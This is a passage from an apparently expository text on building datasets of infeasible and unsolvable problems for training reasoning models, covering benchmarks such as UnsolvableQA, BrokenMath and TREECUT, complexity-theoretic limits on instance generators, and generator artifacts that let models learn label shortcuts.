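*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training. It presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to prove theorems in Lean. In its main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts. This matters when language models translate large numbers of problems into Lean, because faulty translations often produce false statements.

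The system's matchmaker chooses which statement to attempt next. *NanoProof* (2026), which describes an open prover with a similar design, explains that the matchmaker favours statements at the edge of the prover's ability. After some initial attempts, it lowers the weight of statements that the prover always proves or has never proved. In AlphaProof, the weights are 1 for statements at the edge of its ability, 0.1 for undecided ones, 0.001 for those it proves reliably and 0 for those it has disproved.

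AlphaProof still spends some effort on undecided statements but drops disproved ones from the pool. A dataset builder could instead save the disproved statements with their Lean disproofs, which would serve as certificates of infeasibility.

Rewarding only proofs and disproofs removes wrong labels, apart from errors in translating the problem. But a model then gets no reward for correctly predicting that a statement is false if it can't complete the disproof. On hard problems, it could get little reward for either proofs or disproofs.

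### Planting contradictions in contest problems

Most mathematics problems are in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. Peng and colleagues use language models both to write and to check the contradictory mathematics problems in UnsolvableQA. They start from the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that DeepSeek-Reasoner, a strong reasoning model, can solve the original problem.
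2. Have the model plan a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step so that it violates a basic rule of mathematics.
3. Have a model write a new problem that contains the contradiction and resembles the original in style and difficulty.
4. Give the new problem to DeepSeek-R1 without the plan, and see whether it finds a contradiction.
5. If it doesn't, show it the plan and ask again. Discard the problem unless the model now judges it unsolvable.

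This produced 32 unsolvable problems for training and 47 for testing. In one of them, the task is to find the greatest four-digit number N such that changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The problem splits N into its first digit, Q, and the number formed by its last three digits, R, so that N = 1,000Q + R. An added condition requires N and Q + R to leave the same remainder on division by 7.

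Only 5624 and 5694 have the digit property, so N is 5694, Q is 5 and R is 694. But 5694 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, while Q + R = 699 leaves 6. Using 5624 as N also fails. Since 1,000 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, the added condition holds only if 5Q is a multiple of 7. The first digit would therefore have to be 7, but both candidates start with 5.

In this case the label can be proved, because a short program can test all 9,000 four-digit numbers, but Peng and colleagues' procedure doesn't require such a proof. It accepts a problem when a model classifies the problem as contradictory, and in the last step the model has already been given an explanation of why it should be. A convincing but mistaken plan could pass this check, especially because the models that write and check the problems are closely related and may make the same errors.

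Checking the test set by hand reduces this risk, but a human judgment is not a certificate that a program can verify. The training labels are based mainly on the models' judgments, and most are probably correct, but they have not been proved.

The results were also much weaker than on puzzles. After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 40.4% of the contradictory AIME problems, up from 14.8%, but at least 89% of the unsolvable instances of each puzzle type. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.0% of the ordinary AIME problems but recognised only 21.2% of the contradictory ones. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* and likewise found that they often treated flawed problems as sound.

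A model may miss a contradiction because it never tests the extra condition. In the example, it can find N, ignore the condition about remainders and answer 699. The original contest problem doesn't have that condition, so this answer may look familiar and correct.

#### False theorems in ordinary language

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turns contest problems into requests to prove false statements. The conditions don't conflict, so the problem makes sense, but the requested proof doesn't exist. One original problem is to find all functions f that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) on a certain set of large integers. The altered version is to prove that some nonzero function satisfies the same equation on that set.

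GPT-5-mini wrote the altered statements with access to the original solutions, and a medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad revised or discarded them, leaving 501 problems. Another team member reviewed 100 of these and found two that were almost trivial to refute and one that may have been true. An error rate near 1% would mean that about five of the 501 labels are wrong, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of several percent.

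Every model that Petrov and colleagues tested tried to prove the doubtful statement. If that statement is true, the benchmark counted reasonable attempts as failures. Labels are safer when the edit contradicts a known answer, as in the problem about functions. If the official solution correctly shows that only the zero function works, the altered statement must be false. The remaining risk is an error in that solution, which no program has checked.

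The wording of the request also affects whether a model rejects a false statement. Qwen3-4B tried to prove 55.5% of the false statements when the prompt presented them as true, but correctly disproved most of them when asked to. A model may therefore be able to refute a false theorem even if it doesn't object when asked to prove it. Using "prove or disprove" in training instances avoids suggesting an answer. Always using "prove" also trains the model to question the request.

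### Removing a needed fact

Some datasets make word problems unanswerable by deleting information. Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, generates problems about food prices that have a tree structure. One price is given directly, and each further price follows from another by a linear equation. In one example:

- A burger costs 14 dollars.
- Three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers.
- A BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs.

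Three scrambled eggs cost 28 − 4 = 24 dollars, so one costs 8 dollars and the sandwich costs 24 − 13 = 11 dollars. The generator then deletes the second sentence, which links the price of the burger to the price of the sandwich. Under the remaining facts, a scrambled egg could cost 7 dollars and the sandwich 8, or the egg 9 and the sandwich 14, so the question has no single answer.

The label is certain by construction because a tree has only one path from the given price to the price in question, and cutting that path leaves the answer undetermined. A checker can confirm this by verifying two sets of prices that satisfy every sentence but give different answers. This certificate proves that the problem is underspecified and, because both sets are solutions, that it isn't contradictory.

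A model trained on these problems learns to look for a missing link. Ouyang's prompt instructed models to say when a question lacked the conditions needed to answer it. GPT-4o still gave a definite answer to 12% of the unanswerable problems when the original path had two steps, and to 64% when it had eight. On the longest paths, GPT-4o made the most mistakes when the missing fact was near the middle.

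The reasoning model o3-mini did worst on the shortest problems, where it answered 44% of the unanswerable ones. It often detected that a fact was missing but filled the gap with an assumption. After seeing three answerable and three unanswerable examples with solutions, it answered only about 3%. Its errors were partly a failure to identify what response the question called for, which examples could correct without teaching any new mathematics.

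Ouyang's generator needs only a small change to produce contradictory problems. It can keep all three sentences and add one that says the sandwich costs 12 dollars. With prices of x₁ for the burger, x₂ for a scrambled egg and x₃ for the sandwich, the system is

$$x_1 = 14,\quad 2x_1 - 3x_2 = 4,\quad 3x_2 - x_3 = 13,\quad x_3 = 12.$$

Multiplying these equations by −2, 1, 1 and 1 and adding them gives 0 = 1. The weights are a certificate that no prices satisfy all four equations, so "impossible" is now the right answer. If the added sentence gave a price of 11 dollars instead, the problem would be feasible, and the two versions would form a matched pair.

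## Whether fast generators can produce the hard infeasible instances

Gal and colleagues can generate an infeasible formula with 250 variables in a few milliseconds, but every such formula has a seven-step refutation. A more elaborate generator could make the contradictions harder to find. However, under a common but unproved assumption in complexity theory, no fast generator with guaranteed labels can produce every infeasible formula. It's less clear how much this limit matters for training, because a fast generator can still produce very hard instances.

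### NP, coNP and NP-hard problems

Complexity theorists call a program fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of its input's length. They call a certificate short if its length has the same kind of bound.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can check. The question "does this formula have a solution?" is in NP, because a satisfying assignment certifies a "yes". In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Linear programming feasibility is in both classes, because Farkas weights certify a "no". Under the assumption that NP ≠ coNP, no type of certificate that a fast program can check is short for every infeasible formula.

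A problem is NP-hard if a fast program can translate every problem in NP into it without changing the answers. SAT and colouring a graph with three colours are both NP-hard. If NP ≠ coNP, no NP-hard problem belongs to coNP. If one did, we could certify that a formula is infeasible by translating it into that problem and giving the certificate for "no".

### Random bits as a certificate

The limit on generators goes back to *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (Sanchis, 1990), which deals with generating test instances with known answers. Yehuda and colleagues restate its main result, which for formulas means that if NP ≠ coNP, no fast program that generates only infeasible formulas can generate all of them.

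To see why, suppose such a program existed. We could then prove any infeasible formula F infeasible as follows:

1. Give the checker the random bits that lead the program to write F.
2. The checker runs the program with these bits in place of fresh random ones.
3. If the output is F, then F is infeasible, because the program writes nothing else.

A fast program has time to use only polynomially many random bits, so the certificate is short and the check is fast. Every infeasible formula would then have a short certificate, which contradicts NP ≠ coNP.

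The argument requires only that the bits exist, not that anyone can work them out from F. For one of Gal and colleagues' formulas with 250 variables and 1,064 clauses, there are roughly 25,000 bits, most of which choose the variables in the filler. A dataset builder could store the bits as the certificate, but anyone checking it would then have to trust that the generator has no bugs, which a stored refutation doesn't require.

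Feasible formulas have no such limit. Each has a satisfying assignment, so a generator can produce any of them by choosing a random assignment and adding random clauses that the assignment satisfies. However, *Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) discusses a result by Osamu Watanabe that some problems in NP have no suitable generator, even for instances with known solutions, if an unproved assumption about exponential-time computation holds.

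Yehuda and colleagues apply the argument to training data, where a generator outputs both feasible and infeasible instances and a model has to recover the labels. The generator's random bits certify either label, so labelling its instances is in both NP and coNP, even if the original problem isn't.

If NP ≠ coNP, the generated task is not NP-hard, so in that sense it is easier than deciding whether an arbitrary formula is feasible. Suppose a fast program could translate every formula into one that the generator can produce, with the same label. The random bits used to generate the translated formula would then certify the label of the original. Every infeasible formula would therefore have a short certificate, which contradicts NP ≠ coNP.

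The result covers any fast method, including one that rewrites a fixed set of solver-labelled instances, because the set can be part of the program. It doesn't cover the method of Selsam and colleagues, who run an exact solver for every pair of instances they generate. It also doesn't apply to linear programs, because a fast algorithm can decide whether they are feasible. That is why a generator can produce every infeasible linear program by planting Farkas weights.

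### Formulas without short proofs

The missing formulas are those without short proofs of any kind. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) gives Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's definition of a proof system as a fast function that takes a proof as input and outputs the statement it proves. The function's outputs must be exactly the true statements of some type, such as "this formula is infeasible".

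A fast generator of infeasible formulas is a proof system in this sense, except that it may not generate every infeasible formula. Each formula it generates has a short proof of infeasibility, which is the random bits used to generate it.

Conversely, if some proof system has short proofs for a family of formulas, a generator can draw a random string, treat it as a proof, and output whatever formula it proves. This generator would rarely output an interesting formula, but it could output every formula in the family. So a fast generator can cover a family if and only if some proof system has short proofs for all its members.

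Fast generators can probably produce hard infeasible instances by sampling random formulas above the satisfiability threshold. *Many hard examples for resolution* (1988), by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi, gives the classic result, which covers, for instance, formulas with three literals per clause and six clauses per variable. As the number of variables n grows, almost all such formulas are infeasible but require resolution proofs of at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, for some fixed ε > 0.

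This also explains why solvers struggle with these formulas. *On the computational complexity of finding hard tautologies* (Krajíček, 2012) notes that a lower bound on proof length in a proof system is also a lower bound on the running time of the SAT algorithms associated with that system. For most solvers, the system is resolution or one close to it.

However, a family of formulas with no short resolution proofs can have short proofs in another system. Examples include pigeonhole formulas and random formulas with many more clauses. In 2006, Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved that almost all random formulas with at least a constant times n^1.4 clauses have short certificates of infeasibility. Just above that number of clauses, resolution proofs are still extremely long. Formulas with six clauses per variable might also have short proofs in some system that nobody has tried.

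Proving that a family of infeasible instances has no short proofs in any proof system would also prove NP ≠ coNP, and researchers are far from this. For Frege systems, which use the textbook rules of propositional logic, Krajíček reported only quadratic lower bounds, meaning that the proven minimum proof length grows about a hundredfold when the formula is ten times as long. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (December 2026) still listed superpolynomial lower bounds as an open problem for AC⁰[p]-Frege, a restricted type of Frege system.

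#### Giving up certainty

A builder can avoid the limit by accepting a tiny chance of error. As the calculation for eight clauses per variable showed, a program can label large random formulas far above the threshold as infeasible and almost certainly never be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it requires labels that are always right. If such formulas have no short proofs, the program quickly produces instances that no generator with guaranteed labels can cover.

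These instances supply only the infeasible class, though. Random formulas this far above the threshold practically never have solutions, so the builder has to make feasible formulas by planting solutions in them. A planted solution makes some literals more common than their negations, which could reveal the label.

### A problem whose labels depend on the first bit

Yehuda and colleagues also construct a problem for which every fast generator produces useless training data. They start with a hidden set of strings that fast generators almost never produce. The task is to classify an input made of one bit followed by a string that may or may not be in the hidden set.

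| First bit | Is the rest in the hidden set? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 0 | No | No |
| 0 | Yes | Yes |

Since generated strings almost never contain a member of the hidden set, nearly all generated data comes from the two "no" rows in the middle column. A model can then get almost every label right by reading the first bit, but this rule is always wrong on strings that do contain a member of the hidden set.

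The construction is very artificial, since Yehuda and colleagues define the hidden set by listing all possible programs and picking strings that these programs rarely output. They conjecture that many NP-hard problems have milder versions of this flaw, based partly on an experiment with database queries.

The proof also seems to have a gap. Yehuda and colleagues state that recognising members of the hidden set is NP-hard, but the proof shows only that fast generators rarely hit the set. These two properties appear to conflict. If recognising members were NP-hard, a program could plant a solution in a formula and then translate the formula into a member of the set, which would make it a fast generator that hits the set every time. This would fail only if the translation turned almost all such formulas into a few short strings, and that would amount to recognising them as satisfiable. The problem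 affects only the first-bit example, which the argument from random bits doesn't depend on.

### Hard instances from fast generators

The theorem limits how hard generated data can be, but Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't imply that the data is easy. A problem can belong to both NP and coNP and still have no known fast algorithm.

For example, a factoring generator picks the primes 83 and 97, multiplies them to get 8,051, and asks for a divisor of 8,051 between 2 and some limit. The task is infeasible with a limit of 82 and feasible with a limit of 90, and the two primes certify both labels. If the primes had hundreds of digits, a program that could quickly tell whether the task is feasible for any limit could find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range. That would break RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring products of such large primes.

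Cryptography also offers tasks in which individual labels are hard to guess. Krajíček describes one based on a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges the strings of each length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The generator works as follows:

1. Draw a random string v and compute h(v), where h is the one-way permutation.
2. Compute a certain yes-or-no property of v, called a hard bit.
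3. Output h(v) as the instance and the hard bit as its label.

The string v certifies the label either way, because h maps no other string to h(v). To get SAT instances, the generator can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some string maps to h(v) and has a hard bit of 1. The formula is infeasible whenever v's hard bit is 0. If h is one-way, no fast program can predict these labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

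Such data would have correct labels and no usable shortcuts, but it would be worthless for training, since a model couldn't learn to do better than chance either. Useful training instances must be hard enough to require reasoning and easy enough for the model to learn from.

#### Formulas that are hard for one solver

A builder may need only instances that are hard for a particular solver or method of reasoning. Krajíček discusses a theorem about when a fast generator can supply them. The theorem concerns tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment, and negating a tautology gives an infeasible formula.

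A proof system is optimal if its proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system. By the theorem, a fast generator of formulas that are hard for a given system exists if and only if the system isn't optimal. According to Krajíček, most researchers seem to believe that no optimal system exists. If they are right, a fast generator can produce hard formulas for any given proof system, and therefore for any solver based on it.

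The formulas express the claim that a stronger system never proves anything false, for proofs up to a certain length. The weaker system has no short proofs of this claim. But the random-bits argument still applies, so each generator's formulas have short proofs in some other system. So for any one system, a fast generator can produce formulas that are hard for it, but no fast generator can produce formulas that are hard for every system.

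#### When part of the problem is enough

Many applications don't require solving every instance of a hard problem. Yehuda and colleagues note that optimal elastic image matching is NP-complete, yet machine learning does very well in computer vision. Many practical requests that are infeasible also have a short explanation, such as a missing truck or a server with too little capacity. A generator that covers only instances with short proofs can include all of these requests.

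A generator can also produce varied instances without producing every possible one. *Generating hard and diverse test sets for NP-hard graph problems* (1995) presents algorithms that efficiently generate instances with known answers for several graph problems, and proves that the resulting sets are diverse.

Yehuda and colleagues note that the theorem applies only to generators that provide labels, so it doesn't cover methods that need none, such as some forms of reinforcement learning. A builder could follow AlphaProof's approach and reward the model for finding either certificate, a solution or a proof of infeasibility. But a model can't write out a proof that is too long for its budget. It would get no reward on infeasible instances without short proofs, so this method would miss much the same instances as a fast generator.

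### Exact solvers and the exponential time hypothesis

Exact solvers escape the limit because they don't run in polynomial time. Until October 2026, many researchers also believed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for formulas with three literals per clause needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI then proved the hypothesis false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables, m clauses and a fixed clause length has a solution in time

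$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation of ETH, which Anthropic also formalised in Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

Exact solving therefore takes less than exponential time in principle, but still far more than polynomial time, so the theorem about fast generators stands. The discovery also doesn't help label formulas in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

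The algorithm confirms that a formula with only long resolution proofs can have a shorter proof of another kind. A complete record of the algorithm's run proves that a formula is infeasible. For large enough random formulas with six clauses per variable, this record is shorter than any resolution proof, although its length still grows faster than any polynomial.

### What would settle the practical question

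Nobody has proved NP ≠ coNP. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that this question has been open since 1971.

Proving whether NP = coNP would change little for dataset builders. If NP = coNP, some proof system has a short proof for every infeasible formula, and a generator that draws random proofs from that system could in principle produce all of these formulas, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to produce a useful one. If NP ≠ coNP, fast generators miss some infeasible formulas as sizes grow without limit, but a builder still wouldn't know how many they miss at 250 variables or whether those formulas resemble any that matter in practice.

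An experiment could test whether the hard instances a fast generator misses matter for training, at least for a given size and source of problems. Researchers would label a test set with an exact solver and record the length of each infeasibility proof. They would then train one model on the generator's instances and another on solver-labelled instances, and compare the two on test instances with long proofs. If the models did equally well, the missing instances wouldn't matter for training on those problems.

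The test formulas would have to be large enough for proof length to vary widely. Gal and colleagues tested their network on easy benchmark formulas, which are too small. CaDiCaL solves formulas of that size within milliseconds, so none of the infeasible ones has a long proof.

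## How generated instances give their labels away

A generator artifact is a surface feature that correlates with the label only because of how the generator made the instance. A model trained on data with artifacts can learn a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label from the artifact without working out feasibility. This can happen even when every label is correct.

### Rewriting database queries

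Yehuda and colleagues encountered this with a problem about database queries. A query retrieves all the entries that satisfy a list of conditions. One query is contained in another if, in every possible database, all its results are also results of the other. For example, a query for the rows of a table whose first two values are equal is contained in a query for all rows of that table.

Deciding whether one query is contained in a second is NP-complete. A "yes" has a short certificate, a mapping of the second query's variables that turns each of its conditions into a condition of the first. If the first query is not contained in the second, no such mapping exists, so the pair is an infeasible instance.

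The researchers generated their training data as follows:

1. Sample random pairs of queries from a region where containment holds about half the time, so that both classes have the same structure.
2. Label each pair with Vampire, a theorem prover.
3. Turn each labelled pair into 99 more by applying up to three random rewrites that preserve the label, each time starting from the latest version.

Five neural networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points) on 500,000 new pairs made the same way.

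They then tested the networks on solver-labelled pairs that nobody had rewritten. One test set contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Accuracy was lower on this set, although always answering "not contained" would have scored over 90%. The other set had 250,000 freshly sampled pairs, with ten conditions in the first query and eight in the second. About half of these pairs were contained, and accuracy was lower still. The paper shows both results only in a chart. Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to exploit a property of the generator.

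They don't identify the property, but their list of rewrites suggests one. Apart from shuffling the conditions, the two classes get different rewrites.

| Pair | Rewrites of the first query | Rewrites of the second query |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Add conditions, merge variables | Delete conditions, split variables |
| Not contained | Split variables | Add conditions, merge variables |

In contained pairs, the first query gains conditions and loses variables, while the second does the opposite. In the other pairs, the second query gains conditions and loses variables. The last pair in a chain can be 297 rewrites away from the original, so a network could predict many labels by comparing how many conditions and variables each query has.

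The drop in accuracy may also have other causes. The first test set has a different balance of classes from the training data, and the second contains only large queries. A test on original pairs of the same sizes as the training data would have isolated the effect of the rewrites.

This particular clue can be avoided, despite the theorem about fast generators. A builder could use only rewrites that suit both classes, such as shuffling conditions and renaming variables. These rewrites don't reveal the label, but they add little variety because the underlying problem stays the same.

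### Finding a planted core in one pass

The generator of Gal and colleagues leaves a clue that predicts its labels perfectly. With three-literal clauses, its planted core consists of eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negations. A short program can look for them:

1. Read each three-literal clause and sort its variables, which gives a triple such as a, b, c.
2. In a table, record under that triple which of the eight patterns of negations the clause has.
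3. Answer "infeasible" if some triple has all eight patterns, and "feasible" otherwise.

The program always finds the core in an infeasible formula and never finds one in a feasible formula. Suppose the planted solution of a feasible formula makes a true, b false and c true. The generator gives every clause at least one literal that is true under this solution, so it never writes (not a or b or not c). The planted solution also rules out one pattern for every other triple, so no triple can have more than seven of the eight patterns. The program therefore labels all the generated formulas correctly in a single pass, without trying any assignment.

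On large formulas, a model could do almost as well with a cruder rule, answering "infeasible" whenever three clauses share the same three variables and ignoring the negations. With 250 variables there are about 2.6 million possible triples, so if the generator picks variables evenly, three of 1,064 clauses fall on the same triple by chance in only about 3 of every 100,000 formulas. With 15 variables and 64 clauses, this happens in nearly one formula in five, so the rule is less reliable.

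An "infeasible" result from the eight-pattern check is correct for any formula, because the eight clauses cannot all be satisfied at once. Whether a "feasible" result is correct depends on how the formula was generated. Random infeasible formulas near the satisfiability threshold almost never contain this eight-clause core, so the check would classify nearly all of them as feasible and score about 50% on a balanced test set.

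All this follows from the published algorithm and doesn't show what the trained network learned. The network scored 64.0% on benchmark formulas, where the eight-pattern check would have scored about 50%, so it must have learned something else, whether or not it also learned to spot the core.

The filler may also give the label away. In the worked example by Gal and colleagues, the filler uses only variables outside the core. If the generator always did this, the core would share no variables with the rest of the formula, and each core variable would occur exactly eight times, four of them negated. A model could then find the core by checking whether the formula splits into separate parts.

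Disguising the core can create new artifacts. A builder could replace (a or b or c) with (a or b or z) and (not z or c), where z is a new variable. Together the new clauses still imply the original, so the formula stays infeasible, but the triple a, b, c now has only seven patterns. The eight-pattern check therefore misses the core, but the crude rule still works. The new two-literal clause also stands out if all the other clauses have three literals.

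### A network that memorised three contradictions

Selsam and colleagues showed that a network learns to spot planted contradictions. For their second network, NeuroUNSAT, they used three contradictions of three to nine clauses each. Two were pigeonhole formulas, one for two pigeons in one hole and the other for three pigeons in two holes. Each contradiction becomes satisfiable when one of its literals is negated.

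To generate a pair, they started with the satisfiable version, then followed the NeuroSAT procedure of adding random clauses and flipping a literal in the last one. This gave a feasible formula. They made its infeasible partner by replacing the satisfiable version with the real contradiction.

NeuroUNSAT classified the test formulas with 100% accuracy, compared with 85% for NeuroSAT. Unlike NeuroSAT, it also came to classify infeasible formulas with high confidence. The literals of the contradiction formed a separate cluster in the network's internal state 98% of the time.

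Selsam and colleagues don't expect the network to recognise other contradictions. As far as they know, it was "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs", and they found no evidence that it had learned a general procedure for proving infeasibility. The network could still be useful where the same contradictions recur, since knowing which variables are involved can make a proof easier to find.

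This result also shows that matched pairs offer limited protection. The two formulas in each pair differed by a single literal, but that literal was always inside one of three known patterns, so the network only had to distinguish each pattern from its altered version. Matched pairs therefore need edits that vary in both position and form.

### Counts, graphs and added constraints

Many other clues are simple counts, which a builder can often control by making a similar change to the feasible instances that keeps them feasible.

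| How the builder makes instances infeasible | Clue | Change to the feasible instances |
|---|---|---|
| Samples formulas with more clauses per variable | Infeasible formulas are longer | Sample them at the same ratio |
| Blocks a maze with an obstacle | Infeasible mazes have fewer open cells | Add an obstacle in a dead end |
| Deletes facts from a planning task | Infeasible tasks are shorter | Delete facts that a stored plan doesn't need |
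| Raises the demand in a supply problem | Infeasible problems have larger numbers | Raise demand and capacity together |

The last row applies to the library of Parker and colleagues, which can also generate instances without a requested label. A solver has to label these instances, about a quarter of which are infeasible, but they contain no adjustment for a model to detect.

Graph puzzles can leak their labels through the arrangement of their edges. In the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a graph is feasible if it has a route that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Peng and colleagues' appendix gives an algorithm that builds feasible and infeasible graphs separately. It makes a feasible graph by planting a cycle and adding random edges, and an infeasible one by building a graph that is disconnected, has a dead end, or has a bottleneck vertex whose removal would split it.

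Each of these defects rules out a Hamiltonian cycle, and a fast program can test for all three. For example, a vertex with only one neighbour can't be on a cycle, because the cycle has to enter and leave the vertex by different edges. A model can therefore classify these graphs without searching for a cycle.

The same rule fails on the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices with three neighbours each. Removing any two vertices leaves the graph connected, but it has no Hamiltonian cycle. None of the three construction methods can produce it.

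After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the infeasible graphs in the cycle task, up from 57.0%. The share of feasible graphs in which it found a cycle rose only from 37.5% to 41.1%. Much of the gain on infeasible graphs didn't depend on seeing the generator's infeasible graphs, since a version trained only on solvable problems recognised 81.0% of them. The uneven improvement is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut learned in training than it first appears. The model may already have been able to use dead ends and disconnected parts to rule out a cycle. Finding a cycle is also harder than giving a verdict, so some gap between the two scores is to be expected.

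Planting Farkas weights in a linear program adds a row that combines many others. Suppose there are 100 variables and each ordinary row involves five of them, chosen at random. A row that combines forty others then involves about 87 variables. A model can find the combined row by counting the nonzero coefficients in each row.

Combining fewer rows makes the new row less conspicuous but the contradiction easier to find. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that every infeasible system of inequalities in d variables has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, so the added row never has to combine more than d others.

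A better remedy is to give the feasible partner the same dense row with a different limit. If the generator stored a solution x₀ of the original system, it can add

$$-(y^T A)x \le -(y^T A)x_0,$$

which x₀ satisfies exactly. The feasible and infeasible programs then have identical coefficients and differ in a single number.

### Telltale wording

When a language model writes the infeasible instances, their style can reveal the label. In UnsolvableQA, the solvable contest problems come from the AIME, while a language model wrote the unsolvable ones. A model could learn to tell them apart by their style, or from having memorized the published ones. To prevent this, a builder can have the same language model rewrite the solvable problems too.

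The condition that creates the contradiction can also stand out because it is unnecessary. In the problem about the greatest four-digit number N, the added condition is that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The question can be answered without it, which is unusual in a contest problem. A model could learn to answer "unsolvable" whenever it sees an unnecessary condition.

A feasible partner could instead include the condition that N and Q + R + 4 leave the same remainder. This condition holds because 5694 and 703 both leave 3, so the answer is still 699. The model would then have to test the condition to tell the two versions apart.

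Qwen3-4B doesn't seem to have benefited much from such clues, since it still missed most of the contradictory AIME problems after training. But its training set had only 32 such problems, and a larger set would give a model more chances to learn the style.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, give a clear example of wording that overrides content. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 examples, each containing a theorem, a candidate proof and a short comment on the proof. The label recorded whether Lean accepted the proof. The comments came from separate lists of stock phrasings for correct and broken proofs. The lists included several phrasings to discourage memorisation, but each phrasing appeared with only one label.

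A classifier that read the network's internal state at the comment reached 100% accuracy. Ananthula and Kumarappan then paired correct proofs with negative comments and broken proofs with positive ones. The classifier's predictions matched the comment every time and matched Lean's verdict on the proof in only 1% of cases. This was expected, because the experiment was designed to test whether a classifier follows the text it reads. For dataset builders, the result shows that varying the phrasing doesn't remove a clue if each class has its own phrasings.

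Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. It used FEVER, a collection of factual claims with evidence for or against them. A small network predicted the label with 98.4% accuracy from its internal state at the claim, but with only 44.0% accuracy from its state at the evidence. The researchers attribute the high figure to the wording of the claims. But when they kept the claim and swapped the evidence, the prediction from the state at the claim followed the new evidence in 96.0% of cases, which the claim's unchanged wording can't explain.

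### Correlations that belong to the problem

Some surface features predict feasibility even when the generator adds nothing to either class. Adding a clause to a formula can remove solutions but never create one, so longer random formulas are more likely to be infeasible. This correlation is inherent because it follows from the logic of the problem, whereas planted cores and label-specific phrases correlate with the label only because the generator put them there.

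Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this difference in an influential early paper, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each of their problems gives some facts and rules, such as "Alice is kind" and "if Alice is kind and calm, she is happy", and the task is to decide whether another statement follows. If no chain of rules leads to the statement, proving it is infeasible. They generated the problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. In the label-first method, they decided which statements were true and then drew facts and rules that fit.

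They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each kind of data. The table gives its accuracy on the problems that needed the most reasoning steps (six).

| Training data | Rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Rule-first, balanced by number of rules | 97.0% | 68.1% |

Both methods can produce every problem in the space, and the correct reasoning is the same for both. Zhang, Li and colleagues also showed that the network had enough capacity by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. When trained on a mixture of the two datasets, the network scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture but 55.2% after a small change to the label-first method.

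One feature the network used was the number of rules. An extra rule can only add conclusions, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rule-first data, the statement followed in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. Both methods produced this correlation, but at different strengths, so a network that relied on it in one dataset made mistakes in the other.

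To remove the correlation, the researchers discarded problems until half of the statements followed at each number of rules up to 80. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on six-step label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The network was still far from reasoning correctly, so other features must also have affected its answers.

#### The cost of balancing several features

Balancing by discarding soon becomes expensive. If a share p of the instances with some feature belongs to the larger class, the builder can keep only as many of them as there are in the smaller class. To end up with the same number of instances as before, the builder has to generate

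$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Zhang, Li and colleagues looked at problems with 15 facts, of which 90.8% had a statement that followed, so the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average rule length to a narrow range as well raised the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 raised them to 99.1% and about 56. They concluded that removing many such features jointly is computationally infeasible.

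Sampling where the classes are already balanced avoids most of the extra generation needed to balance them. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) translated hard random formulas into English rules, and *Natural Language Satisfiability* later sampled sets of English sentences from a balanced region. In that region, a model given only the numbers of sentences, nouns and verbs can be right at most 65% of the time. Even at the region's edge, full balance would require generating only about 1.4 times as many instances.

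This controls only the features that define the region. For example, two sets of sentences with the same counts can still differ in how often each noun occurs, and some of these differences may predict the label.

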